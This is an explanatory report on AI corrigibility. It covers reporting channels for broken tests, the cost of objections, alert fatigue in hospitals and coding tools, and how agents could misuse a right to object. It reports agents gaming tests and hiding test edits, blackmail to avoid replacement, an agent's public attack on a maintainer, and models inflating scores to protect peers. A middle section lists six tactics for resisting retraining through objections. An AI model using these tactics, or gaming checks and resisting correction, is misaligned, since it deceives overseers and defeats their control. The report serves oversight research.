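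Claude Sonnet 5 asked a question in 45.6% of its runs, more often than any other model, while Gemini 3.8 Flash asked least often, in 8.3%. More questions are not always better. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies user complaints, including some that an agent asked too little and some that it asked too much.

Nobody corrected the agents in these tasks, so the violations were not resistance to a correction. They still matter for the hospital agent because, if it may finish a batch after an ordinary stop order but must halt at once after an emergency one, it has to stay within that permission.

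### A channel for reporting broken tests

Agents might speak up more if they had somewhere to report a problem. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for ways around the obstacles instead of reporting them. OpenAI's later analysis listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the patterns behind the incident.

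Gomez tested whether a reporting tool would change this sort of behaviour, using nine programming problems with defective tests. In one kind of defect, the problem allowed any valid answer but the test accepted only one, so an agent could write a correct program and still fail.

The agents could also cheat, either by writing a program that returned the expected answers without solving the problem or by editing the test files. Gomez counted either as cheating, even if the agent also wrote a correct solution. Eight models from five families attempted every problem five times under each of five conditions, which gave 360 runs per condition and 1,800 in all.

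In one condition, Gomez gave agents a tool that sent a report to a human reviewer. In another, agents had a written policy that listed forbidden practices and told them not to complete a task if doing so would break the policy. In a third, they had both. Gomez compared these conditions with a baseline that had neither, and with a short instruction not to cheat.

Many of the test edits that Gomez audited accompanied a correct solution. The last column of the table excludes those runs, based on Gomez's counts.

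| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs with cheating, leaving out edited tests with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The policy and the tool together worked best on both counts, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the policy. Adding the tool to the policy lowered the rate in the last column by only about one point. On that count, the short instruction did better than the tool alone. The stricter count is still the better guide to honesty, because an agent that edits a test without saying so hides the defect from others. In the four conditions other than the short instruction, agents edited test files in 95 runs and mentioned the edit in their answer in only three of them.

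With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely. The other two were Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 11 of 45 runs at baseline, 13 with the tool alone, 14 with the policy alone and 8 with both. These differences are too small to show that the tool or the policy made the model cheat more, but they show that a channel may do little for some models.

The models did not seem to use reporting as an excuse to give up. They solved 50.6% of the problems at baseline and 52.5% with both the tool and the policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed the most reports. With both the tool and the policy, it filed a report in 24 runs and submitted correct solutions in ten of them.

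### What the models noticed but left out

Many agents that said nothing to the user had noticed that something was wrong. GPT-4o read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments and found concerns about the tests in 797 of the 1,800 runs. The agents mentioned such concerns in their submitted answers in only 213 runs, although they could have done so in every run without a special tool.

This gap suggests that the lack of a tool was only part of the problem. Agents filed a report in 16.4% of runs when they had only the tool and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. Across these two conditions, monitoring the agents' reasoning identified the actual defect in 38.2% of runs, and counting the reports as well raised this to 48.3%. A reporting channel can therefore add to monitoring but would be a poor replacement for it.

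Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect, and agents cheated in only two of the runs in which they filed a report. But every problem that came with the reporting tool had a defect. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound tests, but only without the tool, so the experiment did not measure how often agents would have complained about a sound test. The agents also did not compete with one another or gain anything by making a false report.

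Nine problems from one source are also a narrow basis for generalizing to other work. Baseline cheating rates ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. Gomez screened 14 models and kept only those that cheated in at least 8% of baseline runs, so the results may not apply to models that rarely cheat.

The prompts also recommended reporting. They described it as "always preferable to gaming the tests", and in the combined condition they included an instruction that agents must report a conflict with the policy instead of proceeding. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of this advice. The distinction may not matter much to a hospital that just wants agents to report problems, since it can provide both the channel and the advice. It matters more for predicting whether an agent would use a channel without being told to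 prefer it.

The reports were about broken tests. Most importantly for corrigibility, no person had corrected the agent, so it did not have to choose whether to obey, object or resist.

### When the agent faces replacement

An earlier experiment by Gomez is closer to a case of an AI objecting to a correction. In its fictional scenario, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it. It also learns that the executive is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Across ten models, the rate of harmful action fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when the system had an escalation channel.

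The channel came with a promise of a pause and an independent review. This may have been a large part of its appeal, because a system trying to avoid replacement gains time by using it. The result is good evidence that a legitimate alternative can prevent blackmail, but it does not show that a channel would work as well if the replacement went ahead while someone read the complaint.

This result is awkward for developers who want to hear an agent's objections to retraining without letting the agent delay it. If only the promise of a delay prevents blackmail, a channel that doesn't promise one may offer much less protection. A developer could take the agent out of service during the review, but then the agent might have no more reason to use the channel than to accept the replacement. An experiment could test this by giving some agents a channel with a delay and others a channel without one.

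### An experiment on mistaken corrections

None of these studies gives an agent a mistaken human correction and measures both whether it complies and whether it objects honestly. The patient-records case could be used to test this. An agent would move simulated records, and an operator would order it to stop. The order would arrive mid-batch in half the runs and just after a batch had finished in the other half. Everything else would stay the same, as in the pairs that Liu and colleagues used.

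The operator would then respond to any objection in different ways. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer under mere pressure from one that corrects a wrong answer when it receives evidence. The experiment should reward an agent only for the second kind of change.

| What happens | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| The order arrives in the middle of a batch. | It stops at once and reports the unreadable records. |
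| The order arrives after a batch has finished. | It stops at once and does not object. |
| The operator insists, without evidence, that no records are damaged. | It stays stopped and does not change its report. |
| The operator explains that an intruder was copying the records. | It stays stopped and accepts that there was a good reason for the order. |

The agent stops in every row. The first row requires an objection and the second requires none, so an agent can't pass both by always objecting or never objecting. The third row tests whether the agent can comply without pretending to agree. Researchers could make this row harder by having the operator cite false evidence. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) does something similar with medical questions, in which the user makes a false claim and cites no source, one invented study or several invented authorities.

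To find out whether a reporting channel helps, researchers would compare agents that can write to the operator, agents that can also reach a second person, and agents with no special channel. They would describe the channel neutrally to some agents and recommend it to others. They would also vary whether using the channel paused the correction. Pausing an order to stop would let the agent continue, so they should test that only in a simulation.

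The main measurement should be how many actions the agent takes after the order arrives, which a program can count from the log without relying on the agent's account. Researchers would also check each objection for accuracy, for omissions that could mislead the operator, and for threats or flattery. An agent that stopped immediately but exaggerated the damage would score well on compliance but badly on honesty.

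Such an experiment would need many runs, because even a small loss of compliance would matter. With 360 runs per condition, Gomez could reliably detect a difference of about seven or eight percentage points in the cheating rate. Detecting a fall from 99% to 97% in how often a model stops promptly would take roughly 760 runs per condition, and more if the results varied a lot between tasks.

The corrections should also resemble real ones. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects conversations in which users correct coding agents, interrupt them, reject finished work and report failures. In one, a user asked the agent to update a text file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, without explaining what was wrong. The experiment should require agents to interpret short, irritated messages like this one as well as carefully worded orders.

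Finally, real people should act as the operator in some runs. A simulated operator can show whether an agent objects accurately, but not whether a busy person would read the objection and make a better decision. Some people should start with a mistaken belief and others with a good reason that the agent cannot see. If objections led the mistaken operators to change their orders but also led the others to abandon correct ones, the channel could do more harm than good even if every objection was true.

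## How often can an agent object before people stop listening?

An honest and accurate objection achieves nothing if the operator no longer reads objections. Operators are likely to stop reading them if most turn out to be wrong, which can happen even when the agent judges corrections fairly well.

### Why most objections may be wrong

Suppose people correct an agent 1,000 times, and 50 of those corrections are mistakes. The agent recognises 40 of the 50 and objects to them. It also wrongly objects to one in ten of the 950 sound corrections, which adds 95 objections. Only 40 of its 135 objections, about 30%, are right.

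If the operators were more careful and made only 10 mistakes, the same agent would do much worse.

| | 50 mistaken corrections | 10 mistaken corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to mistaken corrections | 40 | 8 |
| Objections to sound corrections | 95 | 99 |
| All objections | 135 | 107 |
| Share that are right | About 30% | About 7% |

The agent's judgement is equally good in both columns. A smaller share of its objections are justified when operators are careful, because they make fewer mistakes for it to find and slightly more sound corrections for it to misjudge.

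Training the agent to catch more mistakes would hardly help. Even if it caught all 50 in the first case, only about 34% of its objections would be right. If it instead objected to only one in a hundred sound corrections, the share would rise to about 80% in the first case and about 45% in the second.

Objections can be worth reading even when few are right. With 10 mistakes, an operator reads about 13 objections for each one that is right. If each takes a minute to read and the mistake would take a day to repair, reading them saves time, provided the operator keeps reading each one carefully.

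### When is a delay worth it?

An objection that delays a correction costs more than reading time. It is worth making when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that the correction is harmful, *r* is the chance that the overseer then changes course, *H* is the harm avoided, and *C* is the loss caused by the delay.

Suppose the operator tells the hospital agent to replace today's appointment list with yesterday's, erasing a day of changes that staff would need 40 hours to re-enter. About 30% of the agent's objections to such orders are right, and the operator accepts half of those. Waiting therefore saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 hours of work. If the delay leaves two clerks idle for an hour, it wastes 2 hours of work, so the agent should ask first.

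If only 7% of these objections were right, waiting would be worth 1.4 hours and the agent should not delay. It also should not delay if the objections are right as often as before but a tired operator accepts only one in ten of the correct ones, because waiting is then worth 1.2 hours. An agent that objects too often therefore reduces the value of its correct objections too.

*H* includes only the harm that waiting would prevent and a later objection would not. If the agent can save a copy of today's list before replacing it, *H* is close to zero, and the agent should comply and then mention the copy. *C*, the downside of objecting, should include the risk of talking the operator out of a sound correction.

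A corrigible agent cannot grant itself a delay, so the overseers should make this calculation in advance for each kind of correction, using records of past objections. Delay usually does the most harm when the order is to stop, because the agent keeps working while it waits and may not know why the operator wants it to stop.

In the patient-records case, suppose that repairing 3,000 unreadable records would take 100 hours. With the same chances as before, finishing the batch seems to be worth 15 hours of work, and the 40-second delay seems to do almost no harm. But suppose there is also a one in fifty chance that an intruder is copying the records, and that losing another batch would create 1,000 hours of work for the hospital. The expected loss from the delay is then 20 hours, which is more than the 15 hours gained by finishing, so the agent should stop. The answer depends on a small probability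 that the agent has no good way to estimate. An operator who has just discovered an intruder may also be too busy to explain.

An order to stop should also cancel any question the agent has already asked. A *harness* is a program that connects a model to its tools. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets the rule that a stop withdraws every open approval request, so a later answer has no effect. Otherwise, an operator could restart the migration by answering "yes" to an old message.

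### What doctors do with warnings

Hospitals have long used software that objects to human orders. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, a program may warn that the drug interacts with another, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is too high. The doctor can usually withdraw the prescription or override the warning.

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these warnings and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

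In intensive care, doctors override about 90% of drug interaction warnings, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. At these rates, doctors who received 1,000 warnings would rightly override 756, but they would wrongly override 144, which is more than the 100 they would follow.

Outside hospitals, *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one warning in eleven gave doctors a medical reason to act before the patient's next regular visit. The doctors had already dealt with the others, or the warnings did not matter for that patient. One in eleven is about 9%, close to the 7% in the example with careful operators.

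*Alert fatigue* means that people dismiss warnings because they receive too many or because too few are relevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make doctors override warnings out of habit and miss the true ones. A high override rate doesn't prove this has happened, because doctors who read every warning carefully would still override the bad ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, only three of which reported whether overrides were appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so there is no reliable general figure.

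The evidence on whether the warnings help patients is mixed. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. Most of the studies were weak, and the randomised trials showed a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Warnings about allergies, doses and laboratory results were among the types that most often helped.

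Warnings about drug interactions have a poorer record. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions.

A low base rate of harm may be part of the reason. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues studied five Australian hospitals, two of which introduced warnings about drug interactions. Pharmacists found 37,229 potential interactions in patients' records, 200 of which harmed the patient. A program that warned about all of them would have given about 186 warnings for each harmful interaction. The warnings the two hospitals introduced made no significant difference to the rate of harm.

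### Fewer warnings or stronger ones

Sending fewer warnings may not be enough to get people to listen. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing drug interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that doctors and other staff then accepted 3.9% of interaction warnings, up from 2.1%. They did not accept a larger share of warnings about duplicate prescriptions, and they accepted a slightly smaller share of those about allergies. Even the small rise for interaction warnings may not mean that staff were listening more, because they may always have accepted severe warnings more often than intermediate ones.

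A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had a better result. The units showed doctors only the drug interaction warnings that mattered most in intensive care, and the use of high-risk combinations fell by about 12%. Four of the units had not used interaction warnings before, so some of the improvement may have come from adding good warnings rather than removing bad ones.

People also seem more likely to accept a warning if it tells them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, and the figures imply 96% when the patient had not. Perhaps they thought that a patient who had tolerated the drug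 once could take it again. Similarly, an agent's objection is more likely to succeed if the agent reports a half-finished batch the operator cannot see than if it repeats a risk the operator has already considered.

Hospitals can also make serious warnings harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of warning. Mandatory warnings stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, ordinary warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the figures do not show how much of the difference came from the level. But the hospital sent 52,146 reminders and stopped only 517 prescriptions with them, so it could probably have put most of the reminders somewhere less distracting.

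*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarises an older comparison of two hospitals, which had a similar result. Doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital where the software ranked warnings by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital where it did not.

A warning that blocks an order can also do harm. In 2006, researchers in Philadelphia tested a warning that appeared when doctors prescribed the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, a combination that can cause bleeding. Penn Medicine calls it a "nearly hard stop", because doctors could get past it only by certifying, in a deliberately inconvenient way, that the patient needed both drugs. Doctors gave up the second drug after 57.2% of these warnings, compared with 13.5% under the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

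The review board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, although none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would be so clearly effective that withholding it from the other patients would be unethical.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

AI agents already interrupt people often, mostly to ask permission. A coding agent may ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

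Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

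Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Still, they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start and missed more as they tired, so this test can't establish a safe number of interruptions.

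Reviewers also seem to become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the study had no direct measure of its quality.

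Some users give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval showed a command without making its effects clear.

A permission request differs from an objection because the agent is asking about its own plan and doesn't have to think anyone has made a mistake. But operators can easily confuse the two when they appear in the same window, and an operator who has approved 200 routine requests may treat a serious objection as another routine request.

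Doctors usually override warnings and programmers usually approve requests, because those answers let them carry on with their work. An agent should therefore always word its question so that a careless yes leaves the correction in force and only a deliberate answer withdraws it. For example, the hospital agent should ask "Replace today's appointment list anyway?" If it asks "Shall I keep today's list instead?", a tired operator may say yes and cancel a sound correction without meaning to.

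### Choosing when to interrupt

An agent that questioned every order would be slow and annoying. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a machine should consider refusing only when the situation crosses some threshold, such as when an order raises an ethical concern or interrupts a task. Task interruption would be a poor threshold for objections, because nearly every order to stop interrupts a task.

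Severity and reversibility are better thresholds because they determine how much harm an objection can prevent. The agent can also use them to help decide what form the objection should take.

| Form of objection | When to use it | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt, and wait for an answer | The harm would be serious and permanent, and waiting is safe. | The operator orders the agent to delete the old database before anyone has checked the new one. |
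| Comply, then interrupt | The harm is serious, but waiting is unsafe or people can still limit the damage afterwards. | A sudden stop has left 3,000 records unreadable. |
| Comply, and add a note to a daily summary | The harm is minor or easy to undo. | The operator restores an old report that contains a small error. |

An objection that interrupts should be short and easy to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes that the harness show its own warning before the agent's explanation, because a model can describe a dangerous command in reassuring words. An objection could likewise start with the evidence from the log.

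Any delay should also have a deadline. Four of the five harnesses in that test wait indefinitely for approval, which is reasonable when an agent wants permission to act. But if nobody answers an objection to a correction, the correction should eventually take effect.

Combining small questions into one larger one can help keep people's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. People seem to read the plans, though the higher rate may just reflect that plans contain more to disagree with. Similarly, an agent could give a single warning before the migration instead of objecting at every sudden stop. An objection cannot wait for a daily summary if it needs an answer before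 the harm occurs.

Removing the reason for an objection is better still. The same paper reports that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often when it worked in a *sandbox*, a closed area where its commands can do little damage. Writing each batch to a separate area first would likewise remove the hospital agent's reason to object.

### Measuring whether people still listen

The hospital should record what share of the agent's objections the operators uphold, separately for each kind of correction, because an overall average could hide one bad type. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a single combination of drugs caused 49.8% of a hospital's most severe warnings. The rule for delay gives a minimum share of objections that must be right. In the appointment example, waiting loses 2 hours, and a correct objection has a 50% chance of being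 accepted and saving 40 hours. Objections therefore justify a delay only if at least 2 ÷ (0.5 × 40), or 10%, of them are right.

An operator may reject a good objection or accept a bad one, so someone else should check a sample of the operator's decisions. In that hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of the severe warnings, and pharmacists then reviewed overrides. The pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Doctors may have accepted so many because they trust a colleague more than a program, but the pharmacists had also removed nearly all of the false alarms first.

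The person who checks the sample should include corrections that the agent accepted silently. In the first example, the agent missed 10 of the 50 mistakes, and a reviewer who looked only at its objections would not find them. Without this check, an agent could get a high share of its objections right by objecting very rarely.

Ray and colleagues propose detecting fatigue by looking for a lasting fall in the share of warnings that people answer appropriately. A hospital could test for this by occasionally planting a known mistake and blocking the action so that no harm can follow. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting mistakes to test people who approve an agent's actions. If operators miss more of the planted mistakes while the agent's objections remain as accurate, the hospital should cut other interruptions or give the job to different people for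 a while. If the objections have become less accurate, it should move the least accurate kinds to the daily summary.

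## How could an agent misuse the right to object?

Even an honest agent raises some false alarms. An agent that wants to escape a correction can raise them on purpose, and the right to object gives it a permitted way to do so. It can resist the correction by sending messages, without disabling a switch or locking anyone out.

### Six kinds of misuse

Suppose the developer plans to retrain the hospital agent tonight so that it stops faster, and the agent has a flawed goal that the retraining would remove. The agent could misuse an objection in six ways.

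| Misuse | What the agent does | How this becomes resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | It raises a doubt it does not hold, an hour before the retraining starts. | The developer postpones the retraining, and the agent keeps working unchanged. |
| Exaggeration | It describes a small risk of slower transfers as a danger to patients. | The developer cancels because of a harm the agent does not expect. |
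| One-sided reporting | It reports 400 mislabelled training examples but not that there are 200,000 examples in all. | The developer decides on a false picture made of true statements. |
| Invention | It writes fake errors into a log and then cites the log. | The developer checks the claim and finds support for it. |
| Choosing the listener | It takes the objection to a manager who already dislikes the plan. | A person with real authority blocks the retraining after hearing only one side. |
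| Flooding | It files 500 objections in an afternoon. | The retraining waits for the reviewers, or they stop reading and miss the one message that matters. |

Exaggeration and invention involve false statements, which a reviewer can in principle catch. One-sided reporting is harder to catch because every sentence would pass a fact-check. A reviewer who confirms that 400 examples are wrong learns nothing about the other 199,600.

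An agent could misuse the right to object by taking the same objection to different people until one accepts it. Suppose five managers can each halt a retraining, and each independently accepts a weak objection 20% of the time. An agent that may ask only one of them succeeds 20% of the time, but an agent that can keep asking until someone agrees succeeds about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A fixed list of recipients prevents this only if it names one recipient for each kind of objection and anyone higher up who hears an appeal can see the earlier answers.

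An agent can learn these habits without planning to. If a developer rewards a model whenever an operator accepts its objection, training will favour whatever wording gets operators to withdraw their corrections, and frightening wording may do that better than accurate wording.

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used public pressure to contest a decision about its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib, had rejected the code because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. As he recounts in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent could have argued only that its code was sound, but it attacked the person who made the decision in front of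 an audience that had no authority over the code.

Shambaugh had authority over the project but was not the agent's overseer. The agent's anonymous operator later published its instructions, which Shambaugh reprinted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. They included "Don't stand down" and told the agent to push back when necessary. The operator denied ordering the attack, and Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction. A developer who wants an agent to speak up could easily write similar instructions. They encouraged the agent to disagree but did not tell it when to accept a decision.

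### What an interested adviser can convey

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such messages can convey when an adviser knows more than the listener but wants a somewhat different decision.

Suppose an agent finds a fault in its retraining data. Checking the fault properly would take between 0 and 100 hours, with every length equally likely, and only the agent knows how long. The developer wants to pause the retraining for exactly that long. The agent wants an extra 12 hours so that it can keep its present goal for longer. For both, missing their preferred length by twice as much is four times as bad.

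If the developer believed the agent's number, the agent would add 12 to the truth. If the developer then subtracted 12 from every report, the agent would add 24. Because the agent would adjust to any such correction, no exact number can keep a stable meaning.

A cruder message can remove the agent's reason to lie. Suppose "minor" means that the right pause is under 26 hours, and "serious" means that it is 26 to 100 hours. The developer pauses for the midpoint of the reported range, which is 13 hours for "minor" and 63 for "serious". When the right pause is exactly 26 hours, the agent wants 38, which is 25 hours from either midpoint, so it has no preference. Below 26 it prefers the short pause, and above 26 it prefers the long one, so it reports the true range. The pause after "serious" has to be long enough that an agent with a minor fault to report does not want it.

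With more ranges, each must be at least 48 hours longer than the one below it, which is four times the agent's bias. Three ranges would need more than 0 + 48 + 96 = 144 hours, but only 100 are available. A smaller bias leaves room for more ranges. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of ranges for four levels of bias, and the table uses those numbers with the paper's scale converted into hours. The last column gives the developer's root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily.

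| Extra hours the agent wants | Ranges it can report | Developer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact number | 0 hours |
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 11.5 hours |
| 8 | 3 | 16.2 hours |
| 12 | 2 | 18.8 hours |
| 25 or more | 1, so the message is empty | 28.9 hours |

The agent loses from this too. If it could commit to telling the truth, the developer would always pause for the right length of time, and that pause would differ from the agent's preferred length by only 12 hours. So if a developer can train an agent to report honestly, whatever else it wants, the agent's objections become more useful to both sides.

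Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT teaching notes *Lecture 4*, points out that cheap talk conveys nothing when an adviser always wants the same one of two decisions. An agent that opposes its retraining whatever the facts is such an adviser. It would call every fault serious, so the developer would learn nothing about a fault from hearing it called serious.

The developer can still learn something from such an agent by asking a different question. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same from selling either. The buyer wants at most one and has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better. Learning which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The developer might likewise learn little by asking whether the retraining is a mistake, but more by asking which of two data sets contains more errors.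 Wolitzky warns that such answers may be fragile. If the agent has even a slight preference between the data sets, that preference may determine its answer.

The model also assumes that the listener cannot check anything. If the agent names 400 faulty examples and an engineer can open them, the message is no longer cheap talk. Economists have a separate theory for such evidence, in which the adviser cannot lie but can leave things out, as in one-sided reporting.

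Current AI models behave somewhat differently from the adviser in the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models a number between 0 and 1, told them that the listener wanted to match it, and rewarded them if the listener's guess was higher than the true number by a fixed amount. The models usually reported the true number plus this amount and hardly ever gave a vague range. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A listener who knows the amount can subtract it.

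An overseer rarely knows how strongly a hidden flaw biases an agent against retraining, so the overseer can't tell how much to discount the agent's objection. The models also did more when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory predicts. The reasoning models then stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

Overseers should not rely on their own scepticism either. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* cites experiments in which people trusted biased advisers too much even though they knew what the advisers stood to gain.

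### No one may judge their own cause

In 1852, the House of Lords set aside a ruling in favour of a canal company because the judge, the Lord Chancellor Lord Cottenham, owned shares in it. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. The rule that no one may be a judge in their own cause is useful because it applies without proof of bias, which is hard to obtain.

An agent that faces retraining has a conflict of interest, but it may still give evidence, as a shareholder may in a case involving their company. It can say what it knows about the data, but it should not decide whether its objection is good enough to stop the retraining, or have any say in who decides. An order to stop migrating one batch of records creates a weaker conflict, though an agent determined to finish the migration would still have some stake in it.

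Handing the decision to another AI model may not remove the conflict. Potter and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested sometimes acted to protect another AI agent from shutdown without being asked. In one task, a model had to score another agent's failing work, knowing that a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. Some models inflated the score. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models sometimes pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

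*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same tendency, though some rates differed considerably. It also tested four models with a human employee who would lose their job in place of the other agent. The models protected the employee about as much as they protected another agent, so loyalty to other AI systems is probably not the explanation. A reviewer can have a stake in a decision because it cares about someone the decision affects.

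Lynch and colleagues found that models also mislabel transcripts to protect behaviour they approve of. They showed Claude models transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When the prompt added that developers would use transcripts labelled "no" to train the refusal away, five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of calls. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74% of calls, but in only 3% when the prompt said that a "yes" label would count against the behaviour instead.

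Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems because Claude models tend to object to both. The rates would probably be lower for more ordinary material. But a reviewing model may also favor one result when it judges an objection to retraining. The developer should not let a copy of the agent rule on the agent's objection. If the developer uses any model as a reviewer, it should not tell the model what will follow from each verdict, and it should let the model decline to answer. When given that option, the Claude models mostly declined, though some still gave wrong labels in up to 27% of calls.

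### False reports against rivals

In Gomez's experiment on defective programming tests, nearly all the agents' reports were accurate, but the agents had nothing to gain from a false one. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied what happens when agents can gain from false reports.

They simulated three environments in which agents compete. In one, agents advertise products on social media and try to win users' votes. In another, chatbots answer the same requests and users choose between them. In the third, fishing companies share a lake whose fish stock can collapse. Agents had rules to follow, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking them. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent from the simulation.

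Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's study were misaligned. In the main version, the researchers produced these agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, fishing or reports. In the social media and chatbot markets, the misaligned agents filed many false reports against rivals that had followed the rules. The system then removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones.

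On the lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this also served the agent's interests, because a company that overfishes harms everyone else on the lake. An agent's accurate reports may therefore show only that accuracy was in its interest. A hospital could easily overlook this if it used an agent's past reports about file formats to judge how far to trust what the agent says about its own retraining.

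Ye and Steinhardt then tried several remedies. Having a small AI model check each report helped in all twelve combinations of environment and misaligned agent, but agents could still file false reports without penalty. Removing an agent after one failed report deterred abuse well when Ye and Steinhardt had told the misaligned agents to exploit the system. But in the chatbot market with the retrained agents, it worked worse than removing agents at random, partly because honest agents also made mistakes and were removed.

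A gentler penalty worked more reliably. Each agent had a reliability score, which determined how much its reports counted:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *penalty*).

Here *v* is the number of reports a check has confirmed. In the simplest version, the penalty is the number of failed reports, so an agent can keep lying as long as it mixes in enough true reports. In the most robust version, each failed report adds more to the penalty than the last. If the first adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9, a new agent's score falls from 67% to 33% after one failed report. The agent needs 6 confirmed reports to get back to 67% after one failed report, 18 after two and 36 after three. This version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

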